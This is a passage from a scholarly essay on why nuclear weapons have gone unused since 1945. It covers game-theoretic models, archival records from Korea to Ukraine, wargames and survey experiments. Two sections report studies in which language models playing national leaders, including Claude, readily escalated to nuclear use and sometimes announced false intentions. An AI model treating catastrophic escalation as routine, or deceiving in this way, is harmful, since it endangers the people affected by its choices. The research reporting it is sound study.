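Non-use does not clearly meet that last condition. A state that uses nuclear weapons would rather the other state abstained, since it then gets 3 instead of 1. General use is therefore an equilibrium but not a convention in Lewis's sense. The philosopher Seumas Miller made the same point about the stag hunt, Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and concluded that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative. A defender of Lewis could look for the alternative in a different limit, such as "no nuclear weapons except at sea", though Schelling doubted that enemies could converge on anything so complicated. Unlike drivers, who hardly care which side of the road their country chose, both states in the game would lose badly if restraint gave way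 to general use, so they have a reason to defend restraint.

### When expectations are not enough

If the payoff from using the weapons alone were 5 instead of 3, the states would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by using them whatever the other did, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual use. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *The Emergence of Norms*, treats prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems and situations of inequality as separate sources of norms. *Where Do Norms Come From?* (Sunstein, 2015) finds her treatment of the first two still convincing. Norms of inequality, such as those of private property, seem closer to the rules about which states may own nuclear weapons than to the rule against using them.

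A tradition of non-use can rest on expectations alone only if being the sole user is worth less than mutual restraint. Between nuclear-armed rivals, fear of retaliation keeps the sole user's payoff low. Against a state that cannot retaliate, something else must keep it low, perhaps a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains how a norm of cooperation can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. People come to prefer following the norm if they expect others to follow it and think others expect the same of them. If other states' disapproval cut the sole user's payoff from 5 to 3, A and B would be back in the original game.

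But someone has to do the disapproving, and punishing a nuclear state also hurts the punisher. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem with a computer simulation in 1986, and Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt and reran it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). Each of 20 agents could cheat, which earned it 3 points and took 1 point from every other agent. Any agent that saw the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. The more successful strategies spread to the next generation.

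If all 19 other agents were certain to see an agent cheat, each would have to punish the cheating only slightly more than one time in 57 to leave the cheater worse off on average. But agents that left the punishing to others avoided the losses that came with it, so they did better, and in the long run the norm usually collapsed.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that agents should also punish those who fail to punish. He concluded that this could prevent cheating if conditions were favourable at the start. Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation for longer with his numbers and found that the metanorm failed to prevent cheating most of the time, wherever the agents began. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supported Axelrod, but found that metanorms failed between groups of unequal power unless the system of sanctions was more elaborate.

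Nuclear use would be much easier to detect than most cheating, which makes it easier to punish. Governments also have something like a metanorm in secondary sanctions, which penalise those who keep trading with a sanctioned state. The finding about unequal power is more worrying, because the states best able to punish a nuclear user are often its rivals or allies, and few other states could force them to punish it. A metanorm also needs its own enforcers, so the same enforcement problem recurs.

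### Norms that ignore outcomes

None of this is needed if people follow the rule without calculating, as they do under a logic of appropriateness. In *Social Norms*, Elster (2012) contrasts rational action, which has the form "If you want to achieve Y, do X", with action guided by norms, whose simplest form is "Do X" or "Don't do X". Elster also allows for more complex norms that depend on what other people do.

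Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, treats that dependence as the main difference between social and moral norms. People follow a social norm only if others follow it and expect them to, while their commitment to a moral norm does not depend on what others do. For example, people may accept "nobody else pays" as a reasonable excuse for not paying a club's dues, but they don't excuse a soldier for murdering prisoners because his comrades did it too.

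The taboo could be a social norm, in Bicchieri's sense, or a moral norm. Suppose a government defended a nuclear strike by pointing out that two other states had already used the weapons. If people accepted the excuse, the taboo would be a social norm, and a leader who held it might drop it once others did. If they found the excuse as shocking as the soldier's, the taboo would be a moral norm.

Bicchieri also describes a weaker kind of internalisation, in which people follow a learned norm as a "default rule", to save themselves the effort of thinking, until conforming clearly becomes too burdensome. This complicates Tannenwald's argument that people have come to take the taboo for granted and follow it without thinking. Officials who never mention the nuclear option may find it morally unthinkable, or they may be following a default rule they would reconsider if the war went badly. The records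 of a war that never became desperate would look the same in both cases.

Bicchieri reports that people's own moral beliefs often fail to predict what they do, and that their beliefs about what their group thinks predict it better. Most of that research concerns everyday conduct such as honesty, so it may not apply to a president in wartime. But it gives some reason to expect leaders to respond more to other people's aversion to nuclear weapons than to their own.

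### Adding up the costs of a strike

The rationalist and normative accounts fit into a single inequality, which extends the one for deterrence. A state uses a nuclear weapon when

*G* > *pC* + *L* + *bv* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) + *M*

*G* is the gain from the strike, and *pC* is the expected cost of retaliation. *L* is the immediate loss of standing, including penalties such as the sanctions that *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists among the likely consequences of nuclear use. *M* is the moral cost to the leader.

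The remaining term is the value of the convention that the strike might destroy. The convention is worth *v* in every future period, and *b* is the probability that the strike ends it. The discount factor *δ* measures how much the state cares about the next period compared with this one. If *δ* is 0.9, a benefit of 1 in each future period is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9 in total. If *δ* is 0.5, the same benefit is worth 1.

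In one example, a strike would gain a state 6 and the target cannot retaliate, so *pC* is zero. A state guided only by the tradition would lose standing worth 2 and have a 0.5 chance of losing a convention worth 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the convention's future value is 9, so the state's expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 9, or 6.5. A state guided only by the taboo would count the moral wrong of striking as a loss of 7 and would have no other losses. Both states abstain because they would lose more than the 6 they would gain, so their behaviour in a case like this cannot show which account is right.

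The table varies one factor at a time. The last column adds a state subject to both kinds of restraint. Each cell gives the total cost and what the state does.

| Case | Tradition only | Taboo only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: gain 6, discount factor 0.9 | 6.5, abstains | 7, abstains | 13.5, abstains |
| Discount factor falls to 0.5 | 2.5, uses | 7, abstains | 9.5, abstains |
| Convention and reputational penalty already gone | 0, uses | 7, abstains | 7, abstains |
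| Gain rises to 20 | 6.5, uses | 7, uses unless the moral ban is absolute | 13.5, uses unless the moral ban is absolute |
| Newcomer that never absorbed the taboo | 6.5, abstains | 0, uses | 6.5, abstains |

A low discount factor could describe a leader who expects an even chance of losing power in each period. For such a leader, the tradition loses most of its restraining effect, while the moral cost is unchanged. Even in the starting case, the tradition-keeping state would strike if its discount factor fell from 0.9 to below 0.89.

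Once the convention is gone, a state guided by interest has nothing left to protect by abstaining. A secret strike, like the one Tannenwald imagined for Nixon, would produce the same figures. A state that holds the taboo abstains in both situations only if its taboo is unconditional. If the taboo is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, its moral reason to abstain may disappear along with the convention, and then both states would strike.

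If the gain is raised to 20, to represent something like national survival, the moral penalty of 7 and the reputational penalty of 6.5 are too small to prevent the strike, even combined. Only an absolute prohibition of the kind Müller describes still prevents it. For gains between 7 and 13.5, the two penalties would be enough together but not separately.

The pattern reverses for the newcomer, which holds back out of self-interest rather than morality. If the tradition account is right, Schelling's worry that new nuclear states would not inherit the inhibition is therefore less serious, provided the newcomer has some standing to lose. An isolated regime with none strikes, because its cost falls from 6.5 to 4.5.

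Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises roughly approximate such a newcomer. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found little trace of the taboo in the models' reasoning. Claude's responses treated tactical nuclear use as routine escalation management. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because it tried to keep strikes limited and away from cities, though it never expressed horror at them. The models probably also had no lasting reputation to protect in a simulated crisis, so the results do not show whether self-interest would restrain a real newcomer.

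The column for a state with both restraints may be the most realistic. In the starting case, such a state would still abstain if it lost either one. A historian could therefore find sincere moral objections and careful calculations about precedent in its archives without being able to show that either was necessary.

### Where the model is too simple

Some results depend on guesses that no one can check. If a strike were certain to end the convention, the tradition-keeping state's loss would be 11. If the chance were one in ten, the loss would be 2.9. The state forgoes a strike with a gain of 6 only if it puts the chance of ending the convention above about 44 per cent. The gain is just as uncertain. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons offered little in most wars, and in those wars even a loss of 1 or 2 might have been enough to prevent their use.

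Treating the taboo as a cost of 7 also makes it a price, and Elster says a norm is not a price. *Norms as Equilibria* notes that rational choice theorists naturally deal with norms that cut against material interests by adding "social preferences" to what people want. The moral cost in this model is one such addition. It represents a leader's objection to nuclear use but doesn't explain it. Because anyone can account for any case of restraint afterwards by assuming the cost was high enough, evidence for its size has to come from something other than the restraint itself.

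The two columns overlap somewhat, since the loss of standing in the first may depend on other people's moral disapproval. A convention can also give rise to a norm. Lewis argued that people tend to reproach anyone who breaks a convention, because that person is acting against everyone's preferences, so a tradition that began in self-interest may acquire moral force. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this might happen but need not.

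Moral costs can also erode. If the cost of 7 shrank by a tenth each period, it would be about 5.7 after two periods, and the taboo-holding state would launch the strike it had refused. Bicchieri cites norms about smoking and sex as examples that changed quickly. The moral cost could rise again if people saw what nuclear weapons do.

Historians cannot vary one of these quantities while holding the others fixed, but survey experimenters can, at least in invented scenarios. *Atomic Aversion* used a survey experiment to separate moral aversion from judgements of military usefulness. For real leaders, the most useful cases are those in which a nuclear strike offered a substantial gain and the records show what drawbacks they thought it would have.

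## What leaders did in crises from Korea to Ukraine

The Korean War comes closest to that kind of case. American forces faced defeat twice in 1950, and historians can now read much of what two presidents and their advisers said in private.

### Korea under Truman

Truman's advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off during the first year of the Korean War, and the United States moved some atomic bombers to staging areas. According to Tannenwald, the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared, among other things, that the bomb would prove indecisive in Korea and that this would weaken deterrence elsewhere. In November 1950, a State Department official warned that the world would react far worse to an atomic attack than to conventional bombing with the same military results, because people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

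At the end of that month Truman made his careless remark to reporters, and Attlee hurried to Washington. Schelling places the visit during the summer fighting around Pusan, but Attlee came in December, after China had entered the war, so his visit cannot explain why Truman did not use nuclear weapons at Pusan.

Fear of Soviet nuclear retaliation was probably a minor reason the United States did not use the bomb in Korea. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but could hardly threaten the United States with it. American leaders worried at first about some form of Soviet intervention, but they thought Moscow would not risk a world war yet. Truman's government also did not treat the bomb as wholly forbidden. In April 1951 it authorized General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside the country.

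The best evidence of Truman's own aversion to using nuclear weapons is a story Dean Rusk, an assistant secretary of state during the Korean War, told decades later about a dam on the Yalu River. In Rusk's account, the air force chief of staff dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on the dam and barely scarred its surface. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy it, and Truman refused to use one. In June 1952 the United States bombed power plants on the same river with conventional weapons. This suggests that Truman objected to the weapon more than to the target, though he may also have worried less about a wider war by then.

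Truman later said he had resisted generals who wanted to use the bomb on Chinese cities because he could not order the slaughter of 25 million people or a third world war. The first reason is moral and the second is fear of escalation, and he did not say whether either alone would have been enough.

The military objections are also hard to assess. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group told General Douglas MacArthur that Korea offered many "large targets of opportunity", but that his troops had no training in nuclear warfare. Tannenwald noticed that officers tended to find good targets if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed it. Hardly anyone said that there were good targets but that the United States should not attack them. Some officers may have decided first and looked for targets afterwards, so a general who complained of poor targets may have had another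 reason for opposing the bomb.

### Eisenhower and the "false distinction"

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 determined to end the Korean War. By then nuclear bombs were no longer scarce, since the American stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187.

On 11 February the National Security Council discussed Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that had been off limits to attack because of the truce talks. The American commander reported that it was full of enemy troops. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower called it a good target for tactical atomic weapons. Dulles spoke of a "moral problem" and said that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. He thought the United States should try to "break down this false distinction". Eisenhower suggested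 that allies who objected could supply the three or more extra divisions that would be needed if atomic weapons were not used. He then ruled against discussing weapons with the allies at all.

The *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting* (1953) records that on 31 March Eisenhower admitted Korea had few good tactical targets, but thought atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory. When a civilian adviser urged him to use a couple of them, he replied that perhaps he should, but that the allies would react very badly because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. He and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" would have to be destroyed, though Dulles accepted that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for now.

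By May the Joint Chiefs were advising that the United States could not effectively extend the war beyond Korea without a considerable number of atomic weapons. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Eisenhower wondering whether using them might be cheaper, "dollar-wise", than shipping conventional ammunition to the front. The acting secretary of state, Walter Bedell Smith, warned that the boldest plans would probably bring Soviet intervention and might bring general war. He also expected NATO to fall apart for a time, but thought the allies would return if the United States won quickly.

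A week later the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China in case the talks failed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then attack them with atomic weapons. The plan would have broken the convention against gas as well. China accepted terms within weeks, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to carry it out. Tannenwald credits the taboo with preventing casual use of the bomb and giving the talks more time. The evidence supports this modest claim, but American restraint in 1953 also depended on China's decision to settle.

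Tannenwald also says that Eisenhower and Dulles worried far more about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. But Smith did warn of a wider war, and the allies' objections were partly about retaliation. At a conference in Bermuda that December, Winston Churchill told the Americans that a first use would cause worldwide revulsion, and that the British feared Soviet attacks on their cities in return. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Churchill later indicated that an announcement of plans to use the weapons bothered him more than their actual use. So what Dulles called world opinion included fear of Soviet bombs, and Eisenhower heard it from allies he could not do without.

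After the truce, on 7 October, Dulles again told the National Security Council that the United States must somehow "remove the taboo" (*Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1953). Eisenhower told the military to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not in "minor affairs", and said that nothing would upset the world so much as announcing a decision to use them. He soon approved the sentence about treating nuclear weapons like "other munitions". But Smith (1953) told him in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* that the State and Defense departments could not agree on what it meant.

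### Dien Bien Phu and Quemoy

In 1954 Vietnamese communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and American officials discussed saving it with three small atomic bombs. The United States did not use them, and the garrison fell. Schelling cites McGeorge Bundy's view that Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also hoped a strike would help make atomic weapons internationally acceptable.

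The tradition account assumes that leaders want to preserve the habit of non-use. Dulles and Radford wanted to end it, so they saw the damage a strike would do to it as a benefit. If they had been right about American interests, calculation alone would have favoured using the bomb somewhere it would do little harm.

Taiwan's government held Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast. During a crisis there in March 1955, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The United States also made a show of shipping nuclear artillery to Taiwan. Schelling agreed with Bundy that Eisenhower's remark was more an exhortation than a decision, but thought Eisenhower might have been willing to authorise short-range weapons against an invasion force at sea or on an empty beach, and that European allies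 might have approved. China did not invade, so the crisis is weak evidence of what Eisenhower would have done.

### Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the United States had plenty of nuclear warheads and targets for them. Bundy, who was national security adviser when the war escalated, later wrote that low-yield weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear response mattered "very little, if at all". His testimony bears on whether a nuclear patron protected North Vietnam, and it suggests that direct nuclear retaliation was not the main concern.

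Officials did worry that China would send troops, as it had in Korea. The Joint Chiefs thought this less likely than civilian leaders did, and advised in March 1964 that nuclear attacks would have a far better chance than conventional ones of stopping a Chinese offensive. McNamara was appalled at how lightly they accepted the risk of using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues feared escalation partly because it might force them to use nuclear weapons first. Fear of retaliation can explain this only if they also expected the Soviet Union to join in, which most thought unlikely.

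In February 1965 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, told President Johnson that using nuclear weapons against China would put the Soviet Union under almost irresistible pressure to intervene. He added that it would expose the United States to the charge of using such weapons only against people who were not white. American officials had already learned to expect this accusation from Asian reactions to the Korean War.

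McNamara said in a November 1964 discussion of Vietnam that he "could not imagine a case" in which the government would consider nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than his later recollections because he did not yet have a historical reputation to defend. However, he gave no moral reason. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which he marked "virtually unthinkable" but still included, was to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland with low-yield nuclear weapons.

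The Johnson administration came closest to serious planning for nuclear use in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded American marines at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington soon shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumours caused an outcry anyway. Johnson repeatedly asked his generals to assure him that they could hold the base with conventional forces. He clearly dreaded having to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, in keeping with his 1964 speech, but his requests also suggest that he did not consider the matter settled.

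Nixon had fewer inhibitions about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan to bomb North Vietnam's cities and dikes and mine its harbours. A separate, more secret study covered possible nuclear strikes on the railways from China. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after mass protests that October. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, had reportedly opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because Nixon might then lose the 1972 election.

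Tannenwald takes this as evidence that the taboo restrained a president who did not share it. The protesters were objecting to the war, however, and most of Duck Hook was conventional, so Nixon might have cancelled it even if nobody had considered nuclear weapons special. His memoirs support her reading somewhat better. He wrote that before his inauguration he had rejected both using nuclear weapons and bombing the dikes, because the uproar would have damaged American foreign policy "on all fronts". But he put a conventional attack in the same category as a nuclear one, since bombing the dikes would have drowned civilians.

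### The Gulf War and the other nuclear states

In the autumn of 1990, as the United States prepared to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled answering, "Let's not even think about nukes." Military planners did examine some options, mostly for retaliating against an Iraqi chemical or biological attack. That December President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons.

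Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear attack, but his administration did not tell Iraq, because he wanted to benefit from its fear of one. Secretary of State James Baker later called this policy "calculated ambiguity". Nearly a thousand nuclear weapons were aboard American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf. The policy is a problem for anyone who judges a taboo by whether leaders make threats, because Bush's threats became vaguer but did not stop.

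Schelling was confident that if Iraqi chemical weapons had devastated American troops and Bush had felt he must escalate, the military would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons. Bush's decision counts against this, although he made it before anyone had died and could have reversed it. Bush also expected to win without nuclear weapons. An army planner said that using them would lose "the moral high ground". That could have broken up the coalition, so the moral objection was also partly practical.

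Historians know far less about why Israel did not use nuclear weapons in 1973, Britain in 1982, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Egyptian troops on the Suez Canal were a military target, and Schelling wondered whether Israel would have spared them if Nixon had already used the bomb in Vietnam. But none of these wars came to threaten the nuclear state's survival, and Israel and Britain won theirs. The Soviet case is the most impressive of the three because the Soviet Union withdrew without winning. Without records of what Soviet leaders considered, however, nobody can tell whether they rejected nuclear weapons or saw no use for them against guerrillas.

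### Ukraine, 2022

In late September 2022, American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. Earlier estimates had been 5 and then 10 per cent. The 50 per cent figure comes from the journalist Bob Woodward's book *War*, as reported in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. Bunn gives the condition as a threat to Crimea rather than the encirclement of troops at Kherson.

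A conditional estimate is easy to misread. If Ukraine had a one-in-five chance of surrounding the troops, for example, the probability of nuclear use by that route would have been only 10 per cent. This may be why other officials said that autumn that nuclear use was more likely than at any time since the invasion but still not probable, as KSL's *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon* reported.

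The evidence behind the estimate is also unclear. Woodward describes credible conversations inside the Kremlin indicating that Putin was seriously considering a strike. The Arms Control Association reports an October assessment that senior Russian officials, though not Putin himself, had discussed one, which Russia denied. Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen report in *US officials divided over new intelligence suggesting Russian military discussed scenarios* that the assessment was not high-confidence and that some officials thought it might have taken the conversations out of context.

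An official told Sciutto, in *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, that the United States never saw Russia preparing its nuclear forces but might have missed a single small weapon. Washington was alarmed when Russia accused Ukraine of planning to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, because the story could have served as a pretext. On 6 October President Biden said the world had not faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis, according to ITV News' *Joe Biden speaks of possible Armageddon in Ukraine* (2022).

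Biden warned Putin of "catastrophic consequences" without saying what they would be. On 21 October his defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. According to Woodward, Austin said there was "no scale of nuclear weapons that we could overlook". He warned that the United States would reconsider its limits on arms for Ukraine, and that China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. The United States also pressed China and India to warn Russia themselves. Woodward writes that President Xi agreed, and American officials told Sciutto that statements by Xi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had helped.

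American officials aimed their warnings at a leader who weighs consequences. Sending Ukraine more weapons would have punished Russia militarily without a nuclear response, and isolation would have deprived Russia of partners it needed. Biden left the worst consequences vague, which allowed Putin to imagine a wider war. Austin defended Schelling's clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons by refusing to make an exception for small nuclear weapons. These warnings could work even if Putin did not think using nuclear weapons was wrong. If a moral norm helped, it probably gave China and India a reason to object, but fear of a wider war would have been enough reason for them to do so.

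It is hard to know whether the warnings worked. "I can't demonstrate this positively," one of the officials Sciutto quotes said of the Chinese and Indian efforts. Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson in November before Ukraine could surround them, so the condition in the 50 per cent estimate was never met. The White House announced days later that Biden and Xi both opposed nuclear use in Ukraine, too late to affect what Russia did at Kherson.

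Russia's own threats had some success. Putin warned in September 2024 that if a country attacked Russia with conventional weapons and a nuclear power's support, he would treat it as a joint attack by both. In early October Biden was still refusing to let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia because he feared escalation. Russia was using its nuclear weapons for influence, as Schelling said states had done since 1945. Detonating one would have put some of that influence at risk.

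### Wargames

These crises are too few and too different from one another to show whether deterrence, tradition or taboo best explains why nuclear weapons were not used. Most of the detailed records are American, and many of the frankest statements come from memoirs. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times. Kissinger replied that the government had never considered them in any concrete crisis. Even honest leaders may not know which of several good reasons led them not to use the weapons.

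Wargames provide more cases, with notes taken at the time. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of games in which senior American officials played out crises that could lead to nuclear war. The sample was 26 games from 1958 to 1972, according to *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019), and the opponents included states with and without nuclear weapons. Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons against either. They wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

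The reluctance to attack opponents without nuclear weapons is the more useful result, because fear of nuclear retaliation by the victim cannot explain it. The players' reasons fit Paul's account and Mueller's doubts about military usefulness better than they fit an internalised taboo. But officials in a professional game might put a moral objection in practical terms to avoid looking soft. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of games at RAND in the 1950s, argues that understanding the players' ethics requires studying the physical play of the games. Many of the players had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few took nuclear war lightly.

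A game also involves no real deaths, which could make players either bolder or more willing to accept defeat. *Politically unthinkable* notes that nuclear weapons are used in strategists' scenarios, though they have not been used in practice since 1945. It argues that scenarios should include the political difficulties of crossing the nuclear threshold. Pauly's players were officials who dealt with such difficulties in their work, and may have brought them into the game without prompting.

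### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the nuclear taboo but have no experience of living with it, so they offer a rough test of whether knowledge of the norm is enough to produce restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, described only in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, truthfully or not.

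At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose to give way or withdraw. When one side took a nuclear step, including signals and threats, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a random accident built into the game raised it to the top of the scale.

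All three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind from other escalation, but they took it anyway and became cautious only near total war. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never went beyond the lowest level of nuclear use and lost every game against the other two models. When a deadline made defeat look certain, it escalated much further and won most of its games.

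The scenarios may account for some of this, because they told some leaders that their opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that instruction when it threatened a strategic attack. Payne also had no human players to compare with the models. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did, and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects that Payne's results reveal more about language models than about human crises. This is a fair objection to using the results to explain 1962 or 2022, but they still show that a model can recognise the nuclear line and cross it. Payne raises the possibility that human restraint is more fragile than it looks, because people have only faced crises that ended before the pressure became too great.

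## What survey experiments show about public and official attitudes

Crises and wargames make it hard to tell why a leader rejects a nuclear strike, because a strike that looks wrong often looks useless or dangerous as well. A survey experiment can separate some of these reasons. Researchers write a fictional news story about a possible strike, change one detail, and give each version to a random share of respondents. The groups are alike on average, so if their answers differ, the changed detail is the likely cause.

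Suppose one group reads that a nuclear and a conventional strike would kill the same number of people and are equally likely to destroy the target. Anyone who insists on the conventional strike must have a reason other than usefulness. A second group reads that the nuclear strike is twice as likely to work. If 20 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second choose the nuclear strike (invented figures), about 30 per cent of people dislike nuclear weapons but would use them for a better chance of destroying the target. Under a strict taboo, the two shares would be nearly the same.

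This design doesn't separate moral aversion from fear of retaliation or fear of setting a precedent, since all three would lead people to prefer conventional weapons when the odds are equal. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask respondents for their reasons or test how they react to different arguments.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino brought survey experiments to the study of non-use in 2013 with *Atomic Aversion*, in which Americans considered a strike on an al-Qaeda affiliate. Respondents showed only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and became much more willing to use them when nuclear weapons had an advantage over conventional ones in destroying an important target. Those who still objected seemed mainly afraid of setting a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. These results are closer to Paul's account of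 a tradition than to Tannenwald's account of a taboo.

### American soldiers and Iranian civilians

Americans' approval of the 1945 bombings had fallen to 46 per cent by 2015, according to *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Some scholars took the decline as evidence of a taboo. Sagan and Valentino doubted this because no poll had put respondents in Truman's position.

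*Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford University, 2017) describes a July 2015 survey in which a representative sample of Americans considered a modern version of Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship in response to sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to take Tehran or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war. According to War on the Rocks, the war has by then killed more than 10,000 American service members, and the invasion would probably kill another 20,000.

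*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* restates Sagan and Valentino's main result, that 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. In another group, 67 per cent preferred a conventional air strike that would kill the same number. Respondents could also say whether they approved of a strike, regardless of which option they preferred. Sagan reports in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* that 60 per cent approved of a nuclear attack that killed 100,000 civilians, and the same percentage approved of one that killed 2 million.

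These results show less support for noncombatant immunity than for the stigma on nuclear weapons. The stigma had some effect, since support was 11 points lower for a nuclear strike than for a conventional one that killed the same number of people. But killing twenty times as many civilians made no difference to approval. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour nuclear use, and women were at least as willing as men to support it.

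*Kettles of Hawks*, by Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), tested whether Americans were unusual. The researchers told American, British, French and Israeli respondents that terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack on the respondents' own capital (Tel Aviv for the Israelis), with an estimated 3,000 victims. A conventional strike had a 45 per cent chance of destroying the target, and a nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance. In this version, either strike would cause 2,700 casualties among people living near the target. The nuclear strike would prevent 2,700 casualties at home on average and the conventional one 1,350, so someone who counted only casualties would choose the nuclear strike.

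A majority or near majority in each of the four countries was willing to support nuclear use when it was the more effective option. Israelis were the most hawkish and the British the least, with the French and Americans about equal in between. Support fell in all four countries as civilian deaths rose, which did not happen in the Iran study.

### Asking about law and morality

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery suspected that the Iran scenario had produced some of the support it measured. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they reran one of its questions and varied what people heard first. They surveyed 2,500 Americans through the polling company YouGov, according to *Americans to Trump*, their own account of the work for OpenGlobalRights. When respondents had to choose between the ground war and a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 57 per cent leaned towards the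 strike. Among those who first answered a question about whether it is wrong to attack civilians, support was 46 per cent, whatever their answer.

The largest difference came from dropping the forced choice. When Carpenter and Montgomery asked people to say in their own words what they would do as president, only 34 per cent chose the strike. Nearly half rejected both options and proposed to withdraw, negotiate or bomb only military targets. This is a serious problem for the original finding, because a real president also has those alternatives. Sagan and Valentino could answer that Truman's dilemma is interesting because the alternatives look bad, and that a president who has been losing soldiers for months may have already tried them.

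Among respondents who knew that deliberately attacking civilians is illegal, 45 per cent preferred the strike, compared with 72 per cent of those who got the law wrong. But that knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who care about civilians may be more likely to know the law. In a related paper, according to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, the two researchers found that reading the Iran scenario made people much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal.

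Carpenter and Montgomery describe the strike in their survey as saturation bombing. Their results are therefore good evidence that noncombatant immunity restrains people who have been reminded of it, but they provide little evidence about any stigma on nuclear weapons in particular.

### Arguments and counter-arguments

In a real crisis, some people would remind the public of the law and others would argue that it shouldn't matter in this case. Sagan and Valentino tried to reproduce that debate in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2025) by pairing messages for and against nuclear use. Earlier experiments had mostly tested one message alone. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino think a message can change minds only if it tells people something they had not considered, seems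 relevant to the case, and stays persuasive after the other side has replied.

Counter-arguments largely cancelled the effects of most of the messages. The exception was the warning that American nuclear use might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Valentino said that this warning "stuck" and kept reducing support despite objections. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

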